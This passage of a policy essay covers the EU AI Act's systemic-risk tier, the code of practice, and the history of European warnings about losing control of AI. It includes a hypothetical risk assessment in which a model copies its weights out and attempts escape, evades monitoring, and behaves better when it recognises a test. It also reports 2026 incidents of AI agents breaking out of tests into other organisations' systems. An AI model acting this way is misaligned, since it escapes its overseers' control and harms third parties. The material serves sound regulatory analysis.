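Under Article 51, a model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act also has a numerical test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers with a decimal point).

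A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values), the tokens or word fragments in its training data, and six. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

The model is just under the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The European Commission estimated in a 2024 document that such a training run would cost tens of millions of euros.

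Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the threshold. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or fifty times the threshold.

By these figures, the last-minute change from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ mattered because GPT-4 used only a fifth of the computation needed to trigger the presumption at 10²⁶. GPT-4 was the most famous model of the time and the one behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Under the higher threshold, it would have entered the tier only through its business users or by a decision of the regulators. Grok 4 used five times as much computation as even the higher threshold required.

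A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when the largest training runs grow this fast. In 2024 the Commission counted only a handful of companies developing models in the tier. As computation gets cheaper, more models that are nowhere near the frontier cross 10²⁵, while better methods let smaller models do what once required a very large one. The Act allows for both problems. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025)). The Commission can add smaller models to the tier one by one, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, although the European Commission's *General-purpose AI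 obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

### What the developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

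Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. Article 55 then gives them four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
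- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from developing the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against cyber-attack.

The word "developing" was not in the November draft. It matters most for loss of control, because a model could copy itself or attack other computers during training or testing, whereas a biased model does no harm until people use it. It is unclear how far the duty reaches, because the Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission acknowledged this tension in 2024 and promised to clarify it. It still expected talks with developers to begin early in development, since training on this scale takes a lot of planning and the company will know in advance that it will cross the threshold.

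These duties are law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Britain has no equivalent, because AISI still depends on developers' consent.

### An Act that does not mention extinction

One objection to using the tier as evidence of continental fear is that it stops well short of addressing the worst case. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and that none has properly done so. They write that the AI Act "does not directly confront" that risk. They add in a footnote that the Act does not address an AI system escaping human control, although it requires a way to switch off high-risk systems.

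They are right about extinction, since the largest disaster that Recital 110 describes would affect a city, an entire field of activity or a community. But their footnote is hard to accept, because the same recital lists problems of control, alignment with human intent and self-replication. Concern about control also appears outside the recital, which could be read as only commentary. The Commission gives "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as an example of systemic risk, and loss of control later became one of the four risks that developers following the code of practice must assess.

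The absence of the word "extinction" also does not separate the EU from Britain, because politicians on both sides used it in speeches but left it out of texts that others had to sign or obey. Druzin and colleagues themselves quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, warning the UN about the risk of extinction in September 2023. Von der Leyen had given nearly the same warning to the European Parliament that month. The Bletchley Declaration, which many governments had to accept, referred only to "catastrophic" harm.

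Catastrophic risk includes more than extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, and a developer that ignored its model's ability to help with one would be breaking EU law. A regulator is responsible for enforcing this duty, and the governments of all 27 member states agreed to it. The strong claim that the continent cares about rights and not catastrophe is therefore wrong.

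### A late addition to a law about something else

The other objection is that the tier reveals little about the EU's priorities because legislators added it to a law they had designed for another purpose. The history largely supports this. Two and a half years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first drafts of the tier. Much of the early work on general-purpose AI was about sharing burdens fairly between companies. The three largest EU states would have been content without the tier.

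The tier was added late, but it may still have been a deliberate choice. Legislators rejected an easier option, the three-country paper. They also gave the subject its own chapter and a new central regulator, the AI Office, instead of leaving it to the national authorities that supervise most other AI systems. The Spanish presidency expected the office to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI.

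The timetable also gives the tier more prominence than its late arrival suggests. Its duties have applied since August 2025, whereas the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and benefits, which were in the plan from the start, will not apply before December 2027. The Commission attributed the delay to a lack of the technical standards that companies need to comply. Bans on practices such as social scoring, which protect rights, took effect before either, in February 2025. The timetable therefore does not mean that the EU now cares more about weapons than about hiring.

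The moderate claim, that the continent merely puts rights first, therefore largely holds. Most of the Act still concerns uses of AI that can wrong an individual, and threats to fundamental rights are a concern throughout, including in the definition of systemic risk. The systemic-risk tier is narrower and covers very few companies. A British minister would find most of the dangers it lists familiar, but it comes in the fifth of the Act's thirteen chapters, after the bans, the rules for high-risk systems and the labels for deepfakes.

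## What the EU code of practice asks developers to assess

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it gives little detail on how. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to supply it, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only five to 15 companies.

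The code is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Other companies must prove compliance another way, which may bring closer scrutiny.

The code is a useful test of the moderate claim because its drafters had to choose which risks every developer of such a model must assess. If the continent puts rights first even for frontier AI, discrimination should be among those risks. The first two drafts included it, but the drafters removed it from the third.

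### How discrimination left the core list

Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office wrote the code. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). The table shows the core list in each of the code's four versions (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

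| Version | Core risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Core list |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Core list |
| March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | "Potential consideration" |
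| July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Second category, which developers must draw on when looking for further risks |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* records six items on the November list. One was the use of AI to do AI research, which Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* explains might speed up development in unpredictable ways. The drafters soon merged this item into loss of human oversight, so the list still covered it.

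The drafters dropped the item on discrimination in March. In December, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues had still described it at some length in their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They worried about models making important decisions about large numbers of people, and about illegal bias passing from one model into many products. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group with a Brussels office, had already asked for broader wording, arguing that the term "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law is supposed to protect (CDT, 2024). The drafters kept the term in the December draft.

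From the December draft onward, the core risks did not include privacy, child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Under the December draft, companies would still have committed to considering them, but the March draft put them in the same optional group as discrimination.

### Why the drafters moved it

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues called the risks they had removed serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the EU's data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems.

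Their critics reported two further reasons. The first was that harm to rights mostly arises in the products built on a model, so the companies that build those products are better placed to judge it. A language model that slightly favours men's CVs does harm when an employer uses it to rank applicants, and the model's developer may never hear of it. The second was that a systemic risk has to stem from the exceptional capabilities of the most advanced models. Bias can also occur in models far behind the frontier, which are much less able to help somebody build a biological weapon.

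Sixteen organisations and individuals objected in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They argued that training and fine-tuning create some of these risks, so a developer can't leave them all to its customers. They also objected to counting only harms that emerge at the frontier, because under the Act a model can pose a systemic risk through its reach. They cited a letter that raised similar concerns, from representatives of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency who had negotiated the Act.

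The 16 also complained that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many AI companies already had. They wrote that only one of the company frameworks cited in the drafters' explanation seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias. They suspected that the drafters were under pressure to shorten the code so that more companies would sign it.

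At least three of the signatories, 5Rights, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, are based in London. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, also responded separately, calling general-purpose models "the engines powering countless downstream applications". British organisations were therefore asking the EU to take rights more seriously, the opposite of what the usual account would predict. American groups protested too. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in the drafting, said the new text moved away from the spirit of the Act. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, in Tech Policy Press, made much the same complaint.

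The argument about downstream companies is only partly convincing. These companies know how people will use their products, but they often can't inspect or retrain the underlying model. The December draft had allowed for this by accepting that a developer might be able to assess a risk even if it could not reduce it. The argument that other laws are enough has weakened since the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit systems, although data-protection and equality law still apply.

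The worry about fake intimate images also looks well founded, because about nine months after the letter, Grok was producing them in huge numbers.

### What came back in July

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly meets the objections. Developers must always assess the four core risks. They must also list other possible systemic risks and consider five types, one of which is threats to fundamental rights. The examples concern discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child abuse material and fake intimate images. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the warning signs that developers look for in a model.

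This is stronger than the March version, because developers can no longer ignore the second category. But after examining a risk to rights, they can still conclude that it isn't systemic, perhaps because less advanced models pose it too. They can't conclude that about the four core risks. They also have more freedom to decide how much of a second-category risk is acceptable, since they don't have to set measurable capability levels where those don't suit the risk.

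Rights are more prominent in the Commission's description of the rules. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights directly after the four core risks, which could make them look like a fifth.

### The assessment cycle, with an example

A developer has to identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, reduce them and start again. It must complete this cycle before releasing a model and repeat it after important changes, with lighter tests in between.

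A hypothetical company is about to release a model that can work alone on programming tasks for days. Loss of control is a core risk, so the company has to assess it. The company starts by writing down how control could fail. In one scenario, the model copies its weights (the numbers that training produces) to a rented computer and keeps running there after staff shut down the original.

Next the company estimates how likely this is. Testers take a version of the model with few safeguards, put it in an imitation of the company's network and tell it to copy itself out. It succeeds in 24 of 200 trials, or 12 per cent. In other tests nobody tells it to escape, and it tries anyway about once in 100,000 tasks. The company's monitoring software misses 6 per cent of staged escapes. If customers give the model a million tasks a month, it will try to escape about 120 times a year, and the expected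 number of successful escapes that nobody notices is

120 × 0.12 × 0.06 ≈ 0.86 a year

The company must already have decided how much risk it will accept. Suppose it sorts models into three tiers by how often they can copy themselves: under 5 per cent of trials, 5 to 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent. This model is in the middle tier but fails that tier's rule, which allows release only if the company expects less than one unnoticed escape in ten years, or 0.1 a year.

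So the company holds back the release, blocks large outgoing data transfers unless a person approves them, and repeats the assessment. Together, the monitoring software and the block miss only 0.2 per cent of staged escapes, which lowers the estimate to about 0.03 a year, below the limit with some margin. The code requires a safety margin because such estimates are rough. The least certain number here is how often the model tries to escape, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

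Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. If the model later copied itself out of the company's systems, the company would have to report it within five days of finding out. The deadline is 15 days for an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The company chose the limit of one escape in ten years, and another company could set a looser one. CSET points out that fixing the criteria beforehand at least keeps a company from relaxing them as a release date approaches. It also regrets that the public will see little of this, because companies have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

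### The same dangers as AISI, partly from the same people

The code's four core risks are close to what AISI studies. Besides weapons and cyber-attacks, AISI researches loss of control and how models influence people. The lists differ mostly on less central risks. For example, AISI's remit includes child sexual abuse, which the code places only in its second category.

AISI and the drafters of the code also both left out bias, and the drafters did so about a month after AISI changed its name. No published evidence connects the two decisions, but both groups reasoned that other laws or regulators would deal with the problem.

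Three of the four working groups wrote the safety chapter. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, the former Dutch politician who had chaired a discussion at the Bletchley summit. Bengio also led the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned at the summit. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research body, was one of the six vice-chairs and co-wrote Ritchie and colleagues' history of British AI policy.

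In a joint statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs advised the Commission to recruit as AISI does, praising its trips to California to find staff, its unusually high pay for technical experts and its fast hiring. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission has since looked to Britain for expertise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is the lead scientific adviser for enforcement.

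### Whether the list is European or imported

There is a good case that the EU imported the list. Soder and Prović find that, apart from its copyright rules, the code builds directly on principles from the G7, the Seoul summit, and British and American guidance. In their view, the EU mainly gave legal weight to existing norms. Prović works for the AI Office, so she knows the code well but is not a neutral judge of it.

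Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, reached a similar conclusion but was much less happy about it. It complained in comments on the first draft that the drafters had followed some large developers' definitions and given too much space to remote and speculative risks. It wrote of the March draft that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People did not permanently lose control of those agents, but the incident makes the comparison with science fiction hard to defend.

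METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, easily fitted the draft to existing practice when it wrote a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The policy, *Safety and Security Framework*, uses the same four risks and describes its purpose as addressing "potential catastrophic risks".

One can reply that the EU chose to import the list. The AI Act requires the drafters to take account of international approaches, and the Commission appointed the drafters and published their work. National governments and the European Parliament also had a say. The code differs from British practice in what companies have to do, since it prescribes steps, documents and deadlines for meeting a legal duty. The drafters also endorsed the precautionary principle, a familiar idea in EU law that allows action before the science is settled.

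The code's treatment of rights suggests that its drafters did not simply copy the international consensus, since they dropped discrimination from their core list of risks. The G7's list of dangers includes bias, and so does the scientific report that Bengio led. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) therefore called the March draft a global outlier. The core list more closely resembles the safety policies of the large AI companies and the work of AISI.

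On balance, the core list mostly came from outside the EU, though the legal duty behind it is European. For the moderate claim, the list's origin matters less than the EU's adoption of it. The EU now requires developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers such as weapons and loss of control in every case, but lets them judge whether a threat to rights is serious enough to qualify. It thus gives those dangers the priority over threats to rights that is usually attributed to Britain.

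### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code within a week of its publication, and Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta refused. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, and they have to explain their own methods to the AI Office.

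The Commission could not punish anyone during the first year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One was about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI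 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Whether companies had to answer is less clear than press reports suggest. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but according to Mätzler, these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when a simple request concerns an AI system rather than a model, a company may ignore it, though the Commission can fine the company for a misleading reply. It is uncertain whether the same applies to these requests.

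In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to that summer's incidents, in which the two companies' models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". So in one of the first uses of its new powers, the AI Office was asking about the kind of danger usually described as a British concern.

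People who believe a model has violated their rights have fewer options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously, but neither route is open to a job applicant who suspects the model behind a hiring tool is biased.

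The Commission had announced no fine against a model provider by October 2026, and Mätzler's December account mentions requests but no penalties. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. Even the case against OpenAI and Anthropic may be difficult, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Both happened during testing, which may fall under the Act's exemption for research and development.

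## Continental warnings about losing control of AI, 2017 to 2026

When the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations, it was acting on a fear that some continental politicians and scientists had voiced for about ten years. For most of that time, few of their colleagues took it up. It is useful to ask whether each warning survived negotiation and whether anyone with power repeated it, because a list of warnings would show only that somebody was worried.

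### A sentence about survival, cut in committee

In May 2016, more than three years before Boris Johnson mentioned terminators at the UN, Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Much of it dealt with who should pay when a robot injures someone. But in one recital of the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, they might lose the ability to control their creation, and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

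The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee finished in January, omitted the warning and kept only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament adopted the same words on 16 February as recital P of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The recital names no danger and could be read optimistically.

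The committee seems to have been cutting speculation of every kind, hopeful or gloomy, since it also removed Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" and her mention of robots that might become self-aware. Two of its additions suggest that MEPs were not embarrassed by talk of catastrophe. They now considered it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". They also asked for research into possible long-term risks, whereas Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a way of checking results in the short term.

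It is less clear what they meant by control. Human control can mean that an official can overrule a program's decision about somebody's benefits, which protects a right, or that engineers can still switch a system off, which guards against catastrophe. The demand for control "at all times" could cover both. Another recital in the resolution calls for human control to be built into automated decisions, and is plainly about individual cases. Counting every European reference to human control as a warning about runaway AI would greatly overstate the number of such warnings.

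Fear of losing control was present but marginal in the European Parliament of 2017. Even in Delvaux's draft, the survival of the species came after jobs, physical safety, data protection and human dignity. In the final resolution, the Parliament considered it appropriate to start with civil liability. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) reports that the speakers in the debate before the vote wanted more attention to the labour market and to liability. The resolution asked the Commission to propose a directive but could not create one. The Parliament was also not purely continental, because Britain did not leave the EU until January 2020 and British MEPs could vote on the text.

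### The expert group's dispute

The argument resumed in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a committee of 52 experts whom the Commission had asked to write ethical guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz in Germany, wanted the guidelines to cover long-term dangers.

At first he succeeded. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, derives principles such as fairness and human autonomy from the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter. It then lists critical concerns. Four are fairly near-term: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens by governments, and autonomous weapons. After these come three examples of "potential longer-term concerns": conscious AI, AI that makes its own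 moral judgements, and general-purpose AI that improves itself without supervision.

The self-improvement example is a version of a standard argument about loss of control. An AI system designs a more powerful successor, which designs another, and so on. Even if the original developers carefully gave the first system human values, nothing guarantees that each system will pass those values intact to its successor. After enough generations, people could face a very capable system with goals that nobody chose.

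The experts accepted that such systems "still seem to belong to the very distant future", but mentioned them because the possible harm was so large. A danger with one chance in 100,000 of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 100, so a low probability is not enough reason to ignore it. However, the experts also wrote that science cannot calculate the probabilities of some rare events, which means their expected toll cannot be calculated either. Perhaps for this reason, they recommended only that Europe keep these possibilities in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty.

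Some members objected even to that. The draft records that the passage was "highly controversial" within the group, which had not reached agreement on it. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher then at Oxford, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but did not think that was a reason to leave them out.

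The group had received more than 500 comments on the draft by the time it presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April. The final version kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote, according to which some members regarded superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks while many others thought this unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstate the change when they write that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely, apart from a hint in a footnote.

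Metzinger responded with an article in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on their subject. He considered their basis in European fundamental values excellent, but wrote that the substance on long-term risks, specific applications and case studies "has been destroyed". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) includes these quotations. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger write material for the guidelines that the group did not use, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

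Metzinger mainly accused industry of using the debate on ethics to delay regulation. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, or 26 including their lobbying associations, while only four members were experts in ethics. But industry's influence doesn't explain this loss as well as it explains the deletion of the term "red lines", because the members who threatened to walk out over long-term risks were academics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had drawn up red lines that nobody in Europe should cross. These mostly protected rights and ruled out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives pressed the group to delete the term, and it did.

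A philosopher at a German university wanted an official EU text to warn about AI beyond human control, and a philosopher at a British university helped to stop him. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account. The dispute is a reminder that disagreement about AI catastrophe follows intellectual loyalties more closely than borders, though a quarrel between a few professors can't support conclusions about two nations.

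People who feared losing control of AI had raised the concern in an official committee by 2019, but they did not prevail. Metzinger's side did little better the following year, when the Commission published its white paper on AI. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Concern about losing control was still marginal in Brussels. It was hardly central in London either, where the government's 2021 AI strategy did not discuss catastrophic risk until near the end.

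### German and French voices

Metzinger is an imperfect example of a continental fear of catastrophe, because many of the victims he had in mind were machines. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), a chapter he wrote for the European Parliament, he urged politicians to distinguish artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness. He warned that engineers might create a conscious system, on purpose or by accident, and that it might suffer. It would have no legal status or political representation, and no ethics committee would consider its interests.

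In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) added a date to his earlier demand, calling for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. In its draft, the expert group had warned that conscious machines could create large amounts of suffering, and noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build them.

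Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on whether a machine can suffer, and no accepted scientific theory of consciousness can settle that. The dangers in the Bletchley Declaration are different, since they concern harm to people. Metzinger's political argument was more conventional. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which goes back to a lecture he gave at the European Parliament in October 2017, he wrote that many experts expected a turning point in history within the next decade. He argued that political institutions therefore had to adopt a minimal set of ethical and legal limits on AI while they still could, and keep revising it as the evidence changed. A British official could have justified the Bletchley summit in much the same way.

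Other Germans with access to politicians were thinking about a different kind of human control, the kind that protects people's rights. Armin Grunwald heads the office that assesses new technologies for the Bundestag, the German parliament. In a statement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he insisted that AI remain a tool for goals that people set. His examples were discrimination in security and social services, and machines that decide a person's fate by their manufacturer's rules, with no expert checking the result. Grunwald's job gave him a more regular audience among German legislators than Metzinger had.

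An organised warning came later in France. CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which had more than 200 prominent signatories when it was published in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Among the dangers they named were engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so even the French group closest to the supposed British position was concerned about both catastrophe and rights. By contrast, Yann LeCun, the best-known French AI scientist, dismissed fears of an AI takeover as ridiculous in 2023, when he worked for Meta.

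These examples show that some people in Germany and France worried about catastrophe, but they cannot show that the worry was common. Metzinger's setbacks suggest that it was not common among European ethicists. Campaigners were more vocal in the Netherlands, where a movement to pause AI development began in 2023.

### Von der Leyen quotes the experts

The fear entered the centre of EU politics on 13 September 2023, in von der Leyen's annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She quoted a sentence that hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed that May, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one that advises governments on climate change.

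Quoting a warning commits a politician to less than giving one in her own name, but von der Leyen chose to quote one about human survival when she could have quoted one about biased algorithms. As head of the EU's executive, she raised the subject in her most prominent speech of the year, before a Parliament that had removed it from its own resolution six years earlier.

The EU negotiators' agreement that December on the AI Act's systemic-risk tier is one reason to treat the speech as a real change. In 2017 and 2019 the warnings had become weaker at each stage of drafting, but in 2023 the concern about control survived the negotiations and became part of a law. France, Germany and Italy resisted the tier, so the concern can't be called the mainstream view everywhere on the continent, but it was no longer marginal among the people writing the Act.

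### Brussels stays calm in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Virkkunen could discuss loss of control as a normal part of her work. On 25 August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, according to Cakirtekin (2026). She explained that the AI Act had taken the risk into account by requiring developers to assess their models continuously and maintain safeguards.

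Virkkunen described the danger as a matter of security, the word British ministers had put into AISI's name the year before. Without her name, it would have been hard to tell whether the interview came from London or Brussels, at least until she credited the AI Act.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI firmly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Digi24, a Romanian news channel relaying a Politico report, describes the mood in Brussels as business as usual. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helps to lead the Parliament's monitoring of AI, thought the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. Brando Benifei, his Italian colleague, said this was why the AI Act has duties for models with systemic risk, and that Europe now had to enforce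 them fully. A Commission spokesman also pointed to the existing law.

The answer takes the danger for granted, when officials could have dismissed Coxon's warning as absurd. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, called the post ridiculous, but he also saw the alarm as a huge opportunity for von der Leyen to explain why the AI Act exists. The Parliament scheduled a debate on the extinction warnings for 30 September, as part of a regular review with the Commission of how it was enforcing the Act. The AI Office had also hired outside researchers, including the American testers at METR, to help it supervise and evaluate models, which is better evidence of concern than an interview.

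McNamara's answer overstates the law, though, because the Act does not forbid developers to build a model that might escape. The officials also had a reputation to defend. Technology enthusiasts had mocked the EU for years for regulating AI too early, and Coxon's warning let the officials say they had been right.

Loss of control was a mainstream subject in Brussels in 2026, but mostly as something for companies to assess and regulators to check. Few of the people quoted sounded alarmed about extinction, even when a reporter asked about it directly.

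### An AI treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

The European Parliament also called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking a leading role, in what sounds like its most dramatic proposal on AI. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to the Brussels Times.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. Five countries may keep the weapons they already had but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A similar treaty for AI might limit who can train the most powerful models and have inspectors check the data centres. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons must believe it could cause enormous harm, so the comparison is some evidence of a fear of catastrophe.

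The MEPs' call for an agreement is weaker evidence of concern about losing control of AI than the vote suggests. According to The Brussels Times, the agreement would cover technologies with implications for global security and for society, a description broad enough to include surveillance software. The newspaper does not mention loss of control. The MEPs also wanted the EU to expand its own technology and achieve "strategic autonomy" at every stage of AI production. Those aims fit poorly with a treaty designed to keep a technology in few hands, unless Europe expects to be among the few allowed to have it.

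The resolution's main subject was the role of AI in democracy and in the EU's own institutions. MEPs insisted that AI should not replace human political responsibility and called for reform of European electoral law. They proposed adding rights to the Charter to protect people's identity and likeness and to give them clearer information about how automated systems reach decisions. A member who cared only about elections could have voted for the whole text without thinking much about the treaty. The 405 votes therefore show that a comparison with nuclear weapons no longer put off a large majority, but not that the majority feared losing control of AI. The resolution as a whole fits the moderate claim, since most of it concerns democracy and rights.

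### The Dublin summit

The EU's national leaders were slower than its institutions. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their guest speakers were Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and had left Google in 2023 warning of profound risks to society and humanity. The choice of Hinton suggests that the leaders did not dismiss such warnings, since they could have invited a less worrying scientist.

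Much of the talk was about money. In an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026), Macron urged Europe to invest more and decide faster, and von der Leyen called for quicker adoption of AI. She estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment to become technologically independent. The Brussels Times reported that about €30 billion was already on its way to seven very large computing centres. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, spoke of maximising the opportunities and controlling the risks.

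Hinton took part in the session on AI's effects on society. According to the Greek technology site Infocom (2026), the leaders discussed fundamental rights, including those of children, the integrity of democratic processes, the concentration of market power, and cybersecurity in that session. In a note prepared for the meeting, officials had also raised privacy, discrimination, disinformation and cyber-attacks on essential services. The leaders then discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, and Costa thought the EU's experience with the AI Act would be useful for this.

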